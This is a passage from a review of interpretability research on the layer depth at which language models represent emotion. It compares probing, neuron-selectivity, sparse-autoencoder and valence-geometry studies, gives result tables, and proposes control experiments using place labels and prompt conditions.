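Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) used sparse autoencoders in *From Syntax to Emotion*. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a short description of the texts that activate it, so the researchers could see at which layers emotion features became active.

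van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, studied valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant people consider an emotion. They had models write short stories for 171 emotions and averaged the token vectors of these stories to get one vector per emotion. They then found the direction along which the 171 vectors vary most, called the first principal component, and correlated each emotion's position on it with human valence ratings.

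The table compares these results with those of the probing studies.

| Study | Model (layers) | Measure | Tokens read | Prompt | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tak and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B (16) | Probe, 13 labels | Last | Two examples, then "Answer:" | Levels off near layer 10 |
| Di Palma and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B (16), 3B (28), Llama 3.1 8B (32) | Probe, 6 labels | Last | Text only | Peaks at layers 7, 4 and 4 |
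| Di Palma and colleagues | The same three | Probe, 6 labels | All, pooled | Text only | Peaks at layers 1 (tied with 10), 1 and 0 |
| Bollepally and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B (28) | Probe, 10 labels | All, averaged | Text only | Peaks at layer 11, similar from 8 to 17 |
| Zhang and Zhong | Llama 3.2 3B (28) | Probe, 7 labels | Last | Chat format | Peaks at layer 14 |
| Zhang and Zhong | Qwen3 4B (36) | Probe, 7 labels | Last | Chat format | Peaks at layer 27 |
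| Reichman and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B (32) | Selective neurons | All, maximum | Text only | No clear trend |
| Shu and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B (26), 9B (42), Llama 3.1 8B (32) | Features about emotion | Last | Ends with "the emotion implied is:" | Last of three phases |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus 8B (32) | Valence on the main axis | All, averaged | Stories only | Near zero up to half depth, strong from layer 21 |
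| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma 4 E4B (42) | Valence on the main axis | All, averaged | Stories only | Peaks at layer 13 or 16, near zero by 18 |

The measures in these rows differ too much to support a single answer. Reichman and colleagues found that 76% of neurons in the first layer and 76.3% in the last were selective, peaking at 79% in layer 26. They conclude that emotional information is distributed throughout the network.

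However, 98% of neurons counted as selective for sadness, so the threshold may be too easy to pass. A longer text gives every neuron more chances to reach a high maximum. If the sad texts were longer than the rest, most neurons would seem selective for sadness at every depth. Length does vary with emotion in Zhang and Zhong's Reddit corpus, where the median sad text has 27 words and the median surprised one has 12.

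The comparison by van der Ben and colleagues is more informative about differences between models, because it used the same two sets of stories for both. In Apertus, the correlation with valence was near zero through the first half of the network and then rose above 0.60 by layer 21. In Gemma 4, it peaked before the middle, at 0.79 with one set of stories and 0.83 with the other, and then fell sharply. The models differ in architecture, training data and fine-tuning, so the researchers could not identify the cause of the difference.

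Gemma 4 can still hold the valence information after the collapse, because the first principal component is only the largest difference between the emotion vectors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that valence accounts for 40% of the variation at layer 16 and formality for 30%, and that the figures are reversed at layer 18. The first component would then follow valence at layer 16 and formality at layer 18, but a probe could still read valence easily at both. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the valence information does survive the collapse. They compared the overall arrangement of the emotions between layers, and every pair of layers in Gemma 4 scored at least 0.73, on a scale where 1 means that the arrangement is the same.

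Their method follows a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). According to van der Ben and colleagues, the correlation in Sonnet was 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal (how intense or activated an emotion is). Both figures come from a layer somewhat past the middle.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 27B with 205,200 new stories. Valence correlated with human ratings at 0.72, and this result was stable across depth. Arousal reached 0.67, but only late in the network and only with all 171 emotions, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. Two basic dimensions of emotion can therefore have different depth profiles even within one model.

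### How the prompt changes the depth

Maheswaran and Desarkar tested whether prompts and texts could explain why Di Palma and colleagues found emotion in early layers and Tak and colleagues found it in the middle. Their accuracies for the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B can be compared directly because the model and the type of probe stay the same. Each cell below gives the onset layer, again with a margin of 0.02, followed by the best accuracy. Layers are numbered from 0.

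| Texts | No instruction | Plain instruction | Long instruction | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter posts | 3 (0.57) | 22 (0.81) | 3 (0.58) | 22 (0.78) |
| crowd-enVENT | 9 (0.73) | 15 (0.81) | 7 (0.73) | 12 (0.82) |
| Model-written scenarios | 9 (0.97) | 15 (0.97) | 8 (0.98) | 14 (0.98) |
| Dialogues | 13 (1.00) | 16 (1.00) | 15 (1.00) | 12 (1.00) |

The onset ranges from layer 3 to layer 22. The prompt affects it most for the Twitter posts and hardly at all for the dialogues. "Middle layers" fairly describes the few-shot results on three of the four sets of texts, including the results for the corpus and prompt that Tak and colleagues used. It describes the results for the Twitter posts and for the prompts without an instruction less well.

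Maheswaran and Desarkar explain the effect through next-token prediction. When the prompt contains a request for the emotion, the later layers maintain and strengthen the emotion signal because it helps the model predict the next word. Without such a request, information more useful for the prediction can replace the emotion signal.

The full curves for the Twitter posts support the claim about strengthening. With no instruction, accuracy reaches 0.57 at layer 3 and never goes higher. With the plain instruction, it is also 0.57 at layer 3, stays between 0.61 and 0.63 from layer 4 to layer 11, starts to climb again at layer 12, and reaches 0.81 at layer 25. The early rise therefore happens with or without the instruction, which adds a second rise rather than moving the emotion signal from layer 3 to layer 25.

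There is less evidence that other information replaces the emotion. Without an instruction, accuracy on the Twitter posts falls from 0.57 to 0.51 by layer 21 and then recovers slightly. On crowd-enVENT, it barely falls, from 0.73 at layer 16 to 0.72 at the last layer. In the two Gemma models, accuracy on the Twitter posts without an instruction is highest in the last layer. The early peak that Di Palma and colleagues found may therefore be specific to Llama models, the only family they tested.

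The long instruction is a bigger problem for the explanation. It also contains a request for the emotion, but on the Twitter posts its results are almost the same as those with no instruction, in all four models for which Maheswaran and Desarkar report this test. The best accuracy is between 0.57 and 0.59 with the long instruction, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 with the plain one. A request for the emotion is therefore not enough to produce the second rise. Maheswaran and Desarkar conclude from the long instruction only that prompt length alone does not explain the difference between the plain and few-shot prompts.

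One possible reason is that both instructions come before the post, so the prompt ends with the post. The model could then either answer the question or continue the post. If the plain wording makes an answer more likely and the long wording does not, the explanation could still be right in a modified form, in which what matters is the word the model is about to write rather than the request. Researchers could check this by measuring the probability the model gives to emotion words at the end of each prompt.

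Accuracy also depends on the probe. On the same posts, with the same model and no instruction, Di Palma and colleagues reached 0.69 at layer 4, while Maheswaran and Desarkar reached 0.57. Di Palma and colleagues tuned twelve types of classifier, while Maheswaran and Desarkar used one type with fixed settings. Both figures are less impressive than they look, because a probe that always answered "joy" would be right on 35% of the test posts. The two teams still agree closely on the depth.

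### Peaks and plateaus

A study that reports only its best layer can make a flat curve look like a localised signal. Zhang and Zhong describe emotion as peaking in the middle of the network, but their figures for the two models show different patterns:

| Depth | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.144 | 0.143 |
| 25% | 0.736 | 0.636 |
| 50% | 0.776 | 0.721 |
| 75% | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| 100% | 0.767 | 0.788 |

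In Llama, about 94% of the total rise in accuracy above the starting level happens by a quarter of the depth, and accuracy changes by less than 0.01 from half depth to the end. The accuracy curve has a long plateau, with a very slight peak where the plateau begins. In Qwen, accuracy still rises by 0.077 between half and three quarters of the depth, so its plateau begins later.

Sampling error is too small to explain these results. The researchers cut the test set to the same number of texts for each label, which should leave roughly 21,000 texts and a standard error of about 0.003. The slight decline in Llama may be real. Zhang and Zhong suggest that emotion is a little harder to read in the final layers because those layers specialise in predicting the next token. But a decline this small hardly justifies placing emotion in the middle rather than the late layers. Because they tested only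 five depths, the plateau in Llama could start anywhere between layers 7 and 14.

The film-review results of Di Palma and colleagues show that which layer scores best can mean little. In Llama 3.1 8B, their best score for telling positive from negative reviews on one benchmark was 96.05%, at layer 3, and the next best was 95.99%, at layer 14. The test set has 1,821 reviews, so the early layer beat the middle layer by one review.

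Different ways of reading the same vectors can also give peaks at different layers. Maheswaran and Desarkar calculated a direction for each emotion from pairs of texts in which only one text has that emotion, then counted how often that text scored higher along the direction. On crowd-enVENT, with a prompt that asks for the emotion and ends in "Answer:", the best layers in Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 22 for surprise to 31 for disgust. Their ordinary probe had levelled off at layer 12 with the few-shot prompt. The scores along these directions may again have levelled off well before their peaks, but a reader who saw only the best layers would conclude that emotion forms late.

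Readers could more easily judge whether studies agree if each one reported where accuracy levels off, how far it falls afterwards, and how much it varies in between.

### Detecting, distinguishing and naming

"Finding emotion" can mean at least three tasks: detecting that a text is emotional, distinguishing one emotion from another, and producing the right word. Keeman's probes detected emotional content in the early layers and distinguished eight emotions best in later layers.

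For the second task, Shu and colleagues trained probes on the features at the last token in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and examined which emotions the probes confused. At layer 0, the probe labelled everything as anger. By layer 5, the probes separated positive emotions from negative ones. They began to separate fear and sadness from anger around layer 8 and did so reliably after layer 13. They could not separate disgust from anger until after layer 17, and they still confused surprise with joy in the last of the 26 layers.

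Emotions therefore don't all become distinguishable at a single layer in this model. An accuracy curve averages over pairs of emotions that separate at different depths, so its shape depends on the labels. The curve in a study limited to joy, fear and anger could level off several layers earlier than in one that includes disgust and surprise. This alone could lead studies with 6, 10 and 13 labels to find different depths.

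Shu and colleagues sorted the active features into syntax, general concepts and emotion, and found that they appeared in that order. In their view, probes succeed in the middle layers largely because they detect concepts that go along with emotions, while explicit emotion features mostly appear later.

Their example text describes an aeroplane that hits heavy turbulence and suddenly drops. The researchers traced a path in Gemma 2 2B from a feature for stunts and action scenes at layer 16, through one for evacuations and emergencies at layer 17, to one for fear at layer 18. More fear features followed, up to the last layer. A probe at layer 17 could predict "fear" from the emergency alone.

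However, the line between concepts and emotions is not very sharp. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the features using only short topic names. It classed one feature at layer 16 as a concept, although that feature was described as expressions of emotional conflict and interpersonal relationships. It is also debatable whether recognising an emergency comes before recognising fear or is part of it.

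The late emotion features may also come from the prompt, which ends with "the emotion implied is:", so the model is about to write an emotion word. Features for fear in the last layers may represent that word rather than a late stage of understanding the text. Shu and colleagues found that adjusting features from the last phase improved the model's answers much more than adjusting earlier ones. In Gemma 2 2B, adjusting last-phase features raised the average F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, from 0.55 to 0.63, compared with only 0.56 or 0.57 for features from the first or second phase. This fits both explanations, because adjusting the features that directly prepare the answer should also be the easiest way to change it.

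The second rise in Maheswaran and Desarkar's curves could also reflect the model naming emotions rather than distinguishing them. Texts that the model labels wrongly would help to separate these two explanations here too.

### Are the middle layers special to emotion?

Middle layers are good places to read many properties of a text. In *Layer by Layer* (2025), Skean and colleagues report that intermediate layers often provide better representations than the last layer for a range of tasks. Zhang and Zhong summarise similar research, in which intermediate layers tend to keep information relevant to a task and discard noise. Odonnat and colleagues generally recommend 60% of the depth for language models, which is close to the 63% at which emotion levels off in Llama 3.2 1B.

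Any property that depends on several words could be easiest to read in the middle layers, whether or not it involves emotion. A plausible reason is that in early layers, the model has not yet combined the information from different words, while in the last layers, it has to represent the next token, which may have little to do with the property being probed.

Results from the emotion studies also support this. In Tak and colleagues' work, appraisals levelled off at the same layer as emotion. Di Palma and colleagues also classified film reviews as positive or negative from the last token in the same three models. On their three review datasets, the best layer was 8 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B, 13 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B, and between 11 and 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. These layers are all near or slightly before the middle, and later than the best layers for the six emotions.

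If harder distinctions always took longer, this order would be reversed, since two classes should be easier to separate than six. The texts are a likely reason. The word "furious" in a post reveals its emotion early, while a reviewer may praise the acting and still dislike the film. So the amount of context needed to classify a text may matter more than whether the classes are emotions.

Bollepally and colleagues measured how much of their result could come from individual words. They trained a classifier on word frequencies, with extra weight for words that are rare in the corpus. It was right 54.6% of the time, about as often as their probe on the averaged starting vectors. Their best probe did only nine percentage points better, and that gain is the part of the result that needs an explanation in terms of depth.

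### What a control concept has to match

To show that emotion has its own place in the network, a study needs to compare emotion with a control concept, a property of the texts unrelated to emotion. The film reviews are a poor control for the Twitter posts because the texts, their length and the number of classes all differ. A better comparison would keep the texts, prompt, token and type of probe the same and change only the label.

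For crowd-enVENT, researchers could label each event by where it took place, for instance using six classes (home, work, school, outdoors, vehicle and shop), as many as Maheswaran and Desarkar used for emotion. Some of the 21 appraisals that the writers rated are already available, but most are too closely related to emotion to serve as controls. For example, how pleasant an event was nearly determines whether the emotion is positive.

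Identifying the place, the control task, should also be about as hard as identifying the emotion. If words like "office" or "kitchen" appeared in most of the texts, a probe could identify the place in the first few layers, and emotion would seem to form late by comparison. Researchers could check this with a word-frequency classifier like the one Bollepally and colleagues used, and remove texts with obvious place words until the classifier does about as well on place as on emotion.

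Text length would be a useful second control. Using Reichman and colleagues' method to count the neurons selective for long texts would directly test whether the flat profile they found reflects emotion.

Finally, the comparison has to separate the concept from the request. Maheswaran and Desarkar changed the request but always probed for emotion, so their results cannot show whether the second rise is specific to emotion. A study with two questions and two probes could:

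| | Probe for emotion | Probe for place |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks for the emotion | Requested | Not requested |
| Prompt asks for the place | Not requested | Requested |

If accuracy rises again in the middle layers only for the property the prompt asks about, those layers are preparing an answer, and emotion is just one example. If it rises for emotion under both prompts but never for place, the middle layers do something specific to emotion. If it rises for both properties under both prompts, that would suggest that any question makes the model process the text more thoroughly.

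Researchers could use the same four conditions to test Keeman's suggestion about attention if they recorded a and m as well as h. With the plain instruction, onset was earlier in attention than in the feed-forward sublayers in all five models that Maheswaran and Desarkar tested. If the place of the event also became readable from attention outputs before feed-forward outputs, the earlier onset would reflect how these models collect information for an answer, and there would be no reason to tie it to emotion.
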